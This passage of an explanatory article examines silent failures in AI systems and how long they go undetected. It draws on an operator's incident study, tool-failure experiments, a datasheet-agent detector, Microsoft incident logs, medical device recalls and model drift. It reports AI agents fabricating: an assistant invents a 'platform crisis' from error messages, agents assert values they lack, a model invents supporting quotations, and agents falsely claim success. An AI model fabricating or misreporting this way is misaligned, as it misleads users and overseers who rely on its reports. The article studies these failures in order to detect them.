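6. The second round of model calls looked for a theme in them and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
7. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as an ordinary digest.

Wu's most important repair, only three characters long, sent the script's messages to the error channel so they could no longer enter the data. Wu also made the programs handle invalid characters and told the models not to treat error messages as news.

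Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". It goes further than gray failure because the user receives fluent text that looks like evidence that the system is working.

Three other incidents belong to the same class. In one, the assistant stored a system alert in its chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing a security setting. In another, a model received a list of papers relevant to Wu's project and announced a software release that never happened.

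In the third incident, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a simple backup program filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. This suggests that any software can fabricate if its backup output looks like its normal output, although Wu presents fabrication as specific to systems with language models.

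### When models notice a failed tool

Several experiments have tested whether agents recognise bad data from their tools, and how the failure reaches the model seems to matter a great deal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Dishonest answers also became about ten times rarer when the prompt included one additional sentence naming a failure state.

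*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, and the type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Agents usually went wrong when they first accepted the faulty data, before retrying anything.

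The text that Wu's second model received contained the word "Error", but the job presented the text as a finding. Wu later added warnings against fabrication to the prompts and labelled each source by reliability. The patterns these measures targeted became 53% to 92% rarer in the affected job. This is encouraging, but Wu chose the patterns from past incidents, so the figures don't show whether new kinds of fabrication also became rarer.

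### Sixty-seven checks that ran no code

Each of Wu's further checks is an entry in a file, and many contain a short piece of Python code. The program that runs them looked for the code under one field name, but 67 checks stored it under another. A simplified version, with invented names, shows why they passed:

```python
check = {"script": "assert tool_count <= 12"}

code = check.get("code", "")   # no field called "code", so this is empty
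exec(code)                     # runs nothing and raises no error
result = "pass"
```

The check would pass whether there were 12 tools, 18 or 1,000. Wu writes in the study that the 67 checks ran empty code "for months", but according to Wu's posts the first checks of this kind date from 7 April, so they can't have done so for much more than two months. Only 36 existed on 9 April, so at least 31 of the 67 were added later.

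The summary of the results had a related fault: it counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones. The audit therefore reported "all invariants hold" when some of its checks had not finished.

Checks that test nothing are an old problem in ordinary software. Researchers call them rotten green tests, because many tools mark a pass in green. *RTj* (2019), a paper on a program that finds such tests in Java projects, reports 427 of them. One test in Apache Flink, a data-processing system, made its comparisons only under a condition that was never true. A test in another project made its comparisons for each item in a list that was always empty.

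A pass rate can't expose a check that always passes, because a working check also passes when the part of the system it tests is healthy. Counting the lines of code that each check executes would have exposed Wu's 67 checks.

### Diagnostic tools without permission

In the longest failure in the study, macOS, Apple's operating system, blocked backups to an external drive for 60 days. Over several weeks, Wu tested and ruled out six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection. Wu eventually found the cause in the operating system's log. Programs started by the Mac's scheduler do not have full access to the disk unless the user grants it.

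The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction. They were supposed to list things like open files and access rules, but macOS silently denied them access, so they returned nothing. Wu's software recorded the empty results as normal. Each one then counted as evidence against a possible explanation, even though the tool had not been able to check it. Wu's tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

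AI agents face the same ambiguity when they query online services. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) sent 219 slightly wrong requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. When the rule a request broke was in the service's machine-readable description, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the rule was only in the written documentation, the service failed silently in 44 of 61 cases, for example by returning an empty list.

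Li and Guo then gave ordinary tasks to twelve models. The models noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in another 12% they invented a figure. When Li and Guo added the permitted values to the machine-readable description, silent failures fell from 88 in 88 attempts to none in 89. Both researchers work for Monid, the company whose service relayed the requests, but they have published the transcripts.

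### How long the failures lasted and who noticed

Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, without recognising that the name had a special meaning. If that file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code before sending the reply. As a result, the user received no answer to any message.

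Neither end of the range is exact. The study describes a nine-hour outage, shorter than the stated minimum, during which three separate alarms failed. The 60-day maximum includes the time until Wu found the cause of the backup failure. Wu spent weeks investigating it, so the operator must have recognised the problem much earlier.

Wu argues that failures last longest where no test runs, such as in permissions, schedules and the monitoring software itself. Mistakes in ordinary code are found sooner because a test or the next run exposes them. The backup failure, the unscheduled job and the seven days without a watching program all fit this explanation. But the explanation is partly true by definition, because a fault that a test covers is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

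A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 15 of the 22 failures (70%). The clues were ordinary remarks, for example that a digest looked shallow or the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output without writing any code, and says this still finds more silent failures than the automated checks do.

This is a strong argument for reading what a system produces, but the exact share would probably differ elsewhere, because Wu built the assistant and knew what each message should contain. A customer who received the false report about Hugging Face might have believed it.

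### What the audit could prevent

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the version of the audit in place before each one could have caught it.

| Question | Incidents, of 15 |
|---|---|
| **Could the earlier audit have prevented it?** | 0 |
| **Could it have given a partial warning?** | 2 |
| **Had nobody thought of checking that aspect of the system?** | 12 |
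| **Would the checks added afterwards stop it recurring, at least in part?** | 13 |

Wu concludes that an audit prevents old failures from returning but does not predict new ones. The zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the record includes only failures that the checks missed and leaves out any faults that the audit caught in time. The 13 are also Wu's judgements about what the new checks would do, not a count of repeat failures they stopped.

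Fixing one instance of a fault may not stop it from recurring elsewhere. Wu corrected a script that used a piece of software without loading it. Two days later, an automated tool made the same omission in eight other scripts. In all eight, a guard meant to tolerate errors then skipped the new safety code, and every test still passed. Wu now turns such lessons into programs that search all the code for the same mistake. No mistake covered by one of these programs had recurred by the end of the study, but most of the programs had been running for a few weeks at most.

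New safeguards also caused failures. In the May post, Wu recommended letting the audit repair the job schedule automatically whenever it differed from the official list, after a week of observation without errors. By June, a bug in that repair step had created the same duplicate entry three times. Wu then stopped the audit from changing anything and adopted a rule to try to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

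### One system and one record-keeper

The study covers one assistant on one operating system over eight weeks. Its counts can't show how often such failures occur elsewhere, and Wu does not claim they can.

Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the assistant, and nobody else coded them independently. The boundaries between the classes could be drawn differently. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two AI judges sorted agents' behaviour into categories, and their agreement had a Cohen's κ of only 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). κ was 0.91 when the task was to compare answers with a known truth. Wu's dates and counts are therefore more reliable than the classes and causes.

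Claude also helped write the incident reports and the paper. It could have introduced the kind of fault the paper describes, a plausible explanation that the evidence doesn't support. Wu has published the code and all 22 reports, so others can check them.

The selection of incidents distorts the results in two ways. It excludes everything the tests caught, which makes the tests look useless. It also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet, which makes the silent periods look shorter than they are, because the longest periods may not have ended.

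### Planting a fault to test a check

Wu discovered the 67 empty checks by testing a new check with a planted fault, an error introduced deliberately to see whether a check reports it. The check still passed, even though it was supposed to detect that fault. Wu now plants a fault for every new check and removes the fault once the check reports it. The method has also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found only their own copy of it.

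Planted faults can supply the quantity that a pass rate can't, the share *f* of wrong outputs that a check accepts. If an operator plants *n* faults and the check misses *k* of them, the estimate of *f* is *k*/*n*. If the check catches all *n*, the true value could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence. This limit is 95% after one planted fault, 17% after 16 and 6% after 50. Planting one fault per check, as Wu does, is therefore a good way to find checks that never run, but it gives almost no information about how many real faults a working check would miss.

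The calculation also assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones and that the operator has not adjusted the check to catch them. Wu planted 16 faults in the whole system, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system caught all 16 only after Wu added checks in response to the ones it had missed, so the 17% limit doesn't apply to this result.

### Fifty planted faults in a datasheet reader

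In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) used planted faults to test a detector at Infineon, a German chipmaker. Infineon's engineers use an AI agent to look up values such as a sensor's supply voltage in datasheets, which are manufacturers' specifications for their components.

While comparing models for this service, Ye and Lin found that a Qwen model had passed the accuracy check without opening the datasheet. A setting that guaranteed a well-formed answer had also blocked the token the model needs to start a tool call. The model still gave the right value, but it invented a passage of source text to support it.

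A model can answer questions about a popular datasheet correctly without reading it, because it has seen the datasheet in training. When Ye and Lin removed all the document tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 17 of 25 questions and got seven right. Six of those seven were about the best-documented component, and all seven came with an invented quotation. A service that relies on memory like this will make mistakes on less familiar components, and an accuracy test on familiar ones won't reveal the problem.

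Ye and Lin therefore wrote a detector that ignores the answer and examines the log of tool calls. It flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet, or if it never used text search or table extraction, the tools it would need for a second look. To test it, they ran each of the 25 questions twice with Claude, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools. The detector flagged all 50 runs, and accuracy scoring flagged none.

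Both numbers follow largely from the design of the test. Ye and Lin set the answer in every run to a correct one, so accuracy scoring had no errors to find. They also withheld the tools whose use the detector looks for, so it was almost certain to catch the failures. They acknowledge that the detector succeeds "by construction". The test shows that the detector works as intended and that accuracy scoring can't detect whether an agent read the document, but it doesn't show what share of real failures the detector would catch.

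The detector also raised no false alarms in 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. This result is more informative, though the runs repeat the same 25 questions. If each question counts as one observation, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%.

To see what the detector misses, Ye and Lin left the tools working but made them return either nothing or pages from a different component's datasheet. In 100 runs, two models gave eight answers, all wrong. In six of the eight, the model had accurately read the wrong document. The detector can't catch these runs because the agent did use its tools. Accuracy scoring catches them in a benchmark, but an engineer looking up an unknown value has no correct answer to compare against.

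The detector has had little testing in real use. Only 14 of the service's 126 jobs were both logged and of a type it could flag, and it flagged none. A person reading the logs had found both of the silent failures the study reports. Another check in the live service tries to locate each extracted value in the datasheet. In three audited runs, it failed to find 17 of 84 values but raised no alarm, because it reports a problem only when the search itself breaks down.

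A late code review found that the benchmark was also flawed, because the agent's instructions included the correct value and the permitted margin of error. Ye and Lin removed both and reran the tests, but they had chosen the questions and scoring rules while the instructions still contained this information.

### An AI judge inside the system

Because reading the output had worked so well, Wu tried to automate part of it. Each day, a language model reads and criticises what the assistant sent the day before. This AI judge has found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own software. But its first version looked for files in the wrong place, and a fault in how it sampled text made it report that a complete message had been cut off. Wu concludes that an AI judge can fail in all the ways the rest of the system can, so it needs to be tested with planted faults as much as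 any other check.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* describes such a test. The researchers fed false readings to an agent that works with data from the German electricity grid, then asked three language models to explain its behaviour. Every reading was wrong by 600 megawatts, but none of 30 explanations flagged the error. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the error was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The researchers tested just one size of error, so the result doesn't show that AI judges would miss a larger one. They also didn't compare the models with a simpler detector.

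An accurate warning may also have little effect if the agent can ignore it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on research databases that can return a wrong count without an error. Unprotected agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs, and adding an AI judge barely changed that rate. Agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged. The choice of model mattered far less when the harness around the model controlled what happened to a suspect result.

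The warning could also go to a person, but a language model may not be the best way to choose what that person reads. In Advani's study of agents that falsely claimed success, simple statistical detectors found four to eight times as many false claims as the best AI judge for the same amount of human review.

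## How long hidden errors last in larger samples

The errors described so far stayed hidden for hours to years. Each became public because someone investigated it and published the details, so they can't show how long a typical hidden error lasts. Larger samples might, but most measure something else, such as who noticed an error, how long the repair took, or how much a model's performance changed.

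### Thirty-six public incidents

In August 2026, Bajaj used a sample of 50 incidents to estimate how often failures go undetected by every measurement in use. Thirty-six came from public sources such as court documents, regulators' reports and companies' own accounts. She built the other 14 from anonymised failures inside companies and labelled them synthetic. She classed 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

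| Class of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety and compliance**, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| **Integration**, such as a chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| **Evaluation**, such as a benchmark whose answers were in the training data | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
| **Infrastructure**, such as an outage | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
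| **Model drift**, such as an unannounced change by the provider | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| **All public incidents** | 36 | 19 | 3 days |

Even if these incidents were a random sample, the true share of silent failures could be anywhere from 37% to 68%. They are not, because failures that reach a court or a regulator tend to be severe, as Bajaj acknowledges. At least one, the Post Office's Horizon system, did not involve AI. Bajaj wrote and labelled the synthetic incidents herself, so they can't confirm anything about the rest, though she argues that they did not distort the result because the share is 52% when she includes them.

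The evaluation class covers faults in the checks themselves, and Bajaj treats it as silent by definition. Its 100% silent rate therefore follows from the definition. Excluding that class, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because its abstract gives operational failures as the class that is silent by definition. That class has no public incidents, and according to a later passage, people usually detect such failures after a delay.

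The detection times don't fit the label either. In one passage, Bajaj describes silent failures as those that come to light weeks to months later. If more than half of the incidents were silent in that sense, the median detection time would be at least weeks, but she reports three days. The 53% therefore describes how people found the failures and is a poor guide to how long they lasted. Some of the individual times are also doubtful. She gives 48 hours for *Mata v. Avianca*, but the airline's lawyers reported the missing rulings two weeks after the brief was filed.

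A second person, Pandey, labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. Bajaj discloses that she also cites Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) as an example of evaluation blindness. More importantly, the comparison covered only the class of each incident. Bajaj reports no second opinion on which incidents were silent, so the 53% depends on her judgement alone.

### A simulated loss of variety

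The result Bajaj cites concerns a recommendation system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weeks while the variety of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. The data come from a simulation by Pandey, although Bajaj calls them empirical. Pandey generated 100 outputs for each week, drawing them from 20 categories in the first two weeks, 8 in the next two and 3 in the last, and deliberately held accuracy steady. The diversity score is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so it had to fall from 0.20 to 0.03, a 6.7-fold drop that is slightly larger than Pandey states.

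The simulation illustrates how a shop that recommends the same three products to everyone could do well on each recommendation while its regular customers grow bored. But a simulation can't show how often this happens or how long it lasts.

Pandey's results do show that the choice of diversity measure matters. Pandey also calculated entropy, which is high when outputs are spread evenly across categories. Entropy was slightly higher in week 4, with 8 categories, than in week 1, with 20. It was apparently calculated relative to the most even spread possible across the categories still in use, so the disappearance of other categories does not by itself lower it.

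Pandey's accounts of real systems are more relevant but less precise. In one, software that matched clients to their records picked a near-duplicate of the right client. Every later step worked correctly on the wrong profile and passed its own checks, and engineers took several days to notice. In other cases, a loss of variety took one to two weeks to detect, and a ranking system's drift towards sensational content took several weeks. Pandey gives no dates, counts or company names, so outsiders can't check these figures.

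### Incidents inside Microsoft's AI services

A company's incident log is a better source, because engineers record failures as they handle them, including many that never become public. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's log from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports for generative AI services, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services.

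In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the service returned an answer without raising an error, but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often reported these incidents. The heavy reliance on people to notice problems may be partly because the services were new, with almost half still in development or preview.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 severe incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Automatic monitors caught 115 of them (74%). Most of the incidents produced a server error, which software can easily count, so the 74% doesn't measure how often monitors catch wrong answers. The researchers attributed only about five incidents to settings that led to invalid outputs.

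Neither study reports the silent period. Chen and colleagues publish only the time to mitigation, which averaged 1.12 for AI incidents and 0.65 for others, in arbitrary units. Ranganathan and colleagues define a time to detection but don't publish it. They give the time from the start of an incident to its mitigation, which puts an upper limit on the silent period. For three-quarters of incidents, that time was at most about 32 hours in April 2025 and 49 hours in May. Most of the severe failures in this log were therefore detected within about two days, but the log includes only failures that were detected at all.

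### Recalled medical devices

Researchers studying medical devices can start from a list of products that includes those with no known fault, which incident logs leave out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) puts the current total at 1,357. Nearly all reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients.

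Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of all 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of authorisation. After adjustment for medical specialty, type of company and period of authorisation, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

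A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between lacking a clinical performance study and being recalled. Of the 903 devices it covered, 43 had been recalled. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other features, devices with no information about such a study had a recall rate only 1.39 times that of devices with one. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The statistical method deliberately pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

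Many recalls may also have little to do with AI. In the same data, the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine hardware and software and 2.1% for software-only devices.

Ren and colleagues report a median of 458 days, or about 15 months, from authorisation to recall. The silent period of a recalled device can be much shorter than this, because the fault may have begun with a later software update or the maker may have recognised it well before the recall. The other 860 devices may be sound, or may have faults that nobody has discovered.

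### Models that degrade with time

Researchers can also measure how models get worse with age, whether or not anyone notices. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and reported degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. They simulated thousands of deployments by training a model on one year of data and testing it on later data, and did not study models in real use. One neural network predicted well for a year and then got abruptly worse, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data.

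Later studies of systems in real use give a more mixed picture. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a US Veterans Health Administration algorithm that estimates which patients are most likely to go to hospital or die within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients rated most at risk, the share who did so fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, with no significant decline before the pandemic.

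Overall accuracy did not reveal the change. The algorithm classified 89.9% of patients correctly in both years, because a small rise in correct "low risk" labels exactly offset the drop in correct "high risk" ones.

Yet the algorithm had not become much worse at finding the right patients. In both years it flagged about 48% of the patients who went to hospital or died, but their share of all patients fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, fewer bad outcomes will mean more false alarms. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (2026) describes a similar effect. One performance measure fell from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 over twelve months, but denials had also become rarer. A measure that doesn't depend on how common denials are fell by only 0.035.

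In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) found clearer signs of decline in four hospital systems over 18 to 24 months. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened earliest and most consistently. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them will have the outcome. One system predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day. In its first six months, its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have had little reason to investigate.

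AUROC can improve while predictions become less useful. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 estimated how many emergency patients would need a bed. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 on the training data to 0.875 over the following six years, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 figure makes the model look better than it was because it was measured on the same patients the model had learned from.

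Some models keep their ranking ability for a long time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) reports that a model trained only on Hong Kong patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852 on patients from 2018. A model trained on patients from 2017 did only slightly better, at 0.878.

These studies report when performance changed rather than when an operator noticed. But Kopanitsa identifies a minimum delay for any check that compares predictions with outcomes, which is the time the outcomes take to arrive. This was one to three days for the intensive-care system and two to eight weeks for one that helped with diagnosis. Hospitals could see missing or late input data immediately, and these problems often gave an earlier warning.

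### Why discovered errors seem short-lived

Like Wu's record of one assistant, an incident log leaves out errors that nobody has found, and the longest-lasting errors are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose 30 faults begin during a new system's first three months. The operator finds half of them after a week, and the other half last two years. Six months after launch, the log contains 15 faults with an average duration of one week. The true average for all 30 is

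(15 × 1 + 15 × 104) / 30 = 52.5 weeks,

or about twelve months. The operator will have no reason to doubt the figure of one week until the first of the long-lasting faults comes to light, at least 18 months later. A larger sample wouldn't help. If there were 3,000 faults in the same proportions, the log would still give an average of one week, with more apparent precision.

A short study can also miss errors that take a long time to surface. The study of recalled medical devices ended a year after November 2023, so if the FDA authorised a device that month, the study could count only a recall within the device's first year.

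Other sampling methods make errors seem to last longer than they usually do. Suppose a system gains ten faults every month, five that last a week and five that last two years. After the system has run for two years, an audit that caught every fault active on a typical day would find about 120 of the two-year faults and one of the week-long ones. Court cases and news reports may also over-represent long-lasting errors, which have more time to do harm. In a public sample like Bajaj's, the two biases work in opposite directions, and the data don't show which is stronger.

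### Data that would correct the bias

Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled within one year of authorisation, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. They used survival analysis, a standard statistical method for events that may not have happened yet. It treats a device with no recall as "censored", meaning that it went without a recall at least until the end of the study. The five-year estimate is higher than the simple share of devices recalled, 6.3%, because many devices had been on the market for less than five years. Recalls were still most frequent in the first year, so the early peak is not just a result of short follow-up.

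The method worked because the researchers had a list of both recalled and unrecalled devices. Nobody has such a list for hidden faults, because an operator can't record a fault as "still undiscovered after six months" without knowing that it exists.

Planted faults avoid this problem because the operator knows when each one began. If the operator had planted the 30 faults in the first example, the six-month record would show that the checks found 15 after a week and missed the other 15 for at least three months. The operator still couldn't calculate the average time a fault stayed hidden, but would know it was more than a week.

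Operators can also search for old errors by keeping a random sample of past inputs and outputs and asking experts to examine it again a year or two later, with better tools. Running the same inputs through archived versions of the system would help show when each error began. The sample has to be random because outputs that drew complaints would mostly reveal errors the operator already knows about.

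Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose users report 12 faults and an audit finds 10, including 5 of the same ones. The audit found 5 of the users' 12, so if it finds the same proportion of all faults, the total is

12 × 10 / 5 = 24.

Users and auditors have found 17 different faults between them, which leaves an estimated 7 still to be found. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious faults, and it doesn't include faults that neither search could detect.

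Better public records would help too. According to Bajaj, neither the AI Incident Database, which has more than 600 incidents, nor the similar AIAAIC repository has a structured record of how detectable each failure was. Each entry would need to show when the fault began, when someone outside first reported it, when the operator recognized it and when it was repaired. Researchers would then need to choose faults that began in the same period and follow them for long enough. In the first example, a researcher who waited until 27 months after the launch would have all 30 faults and the correct average.
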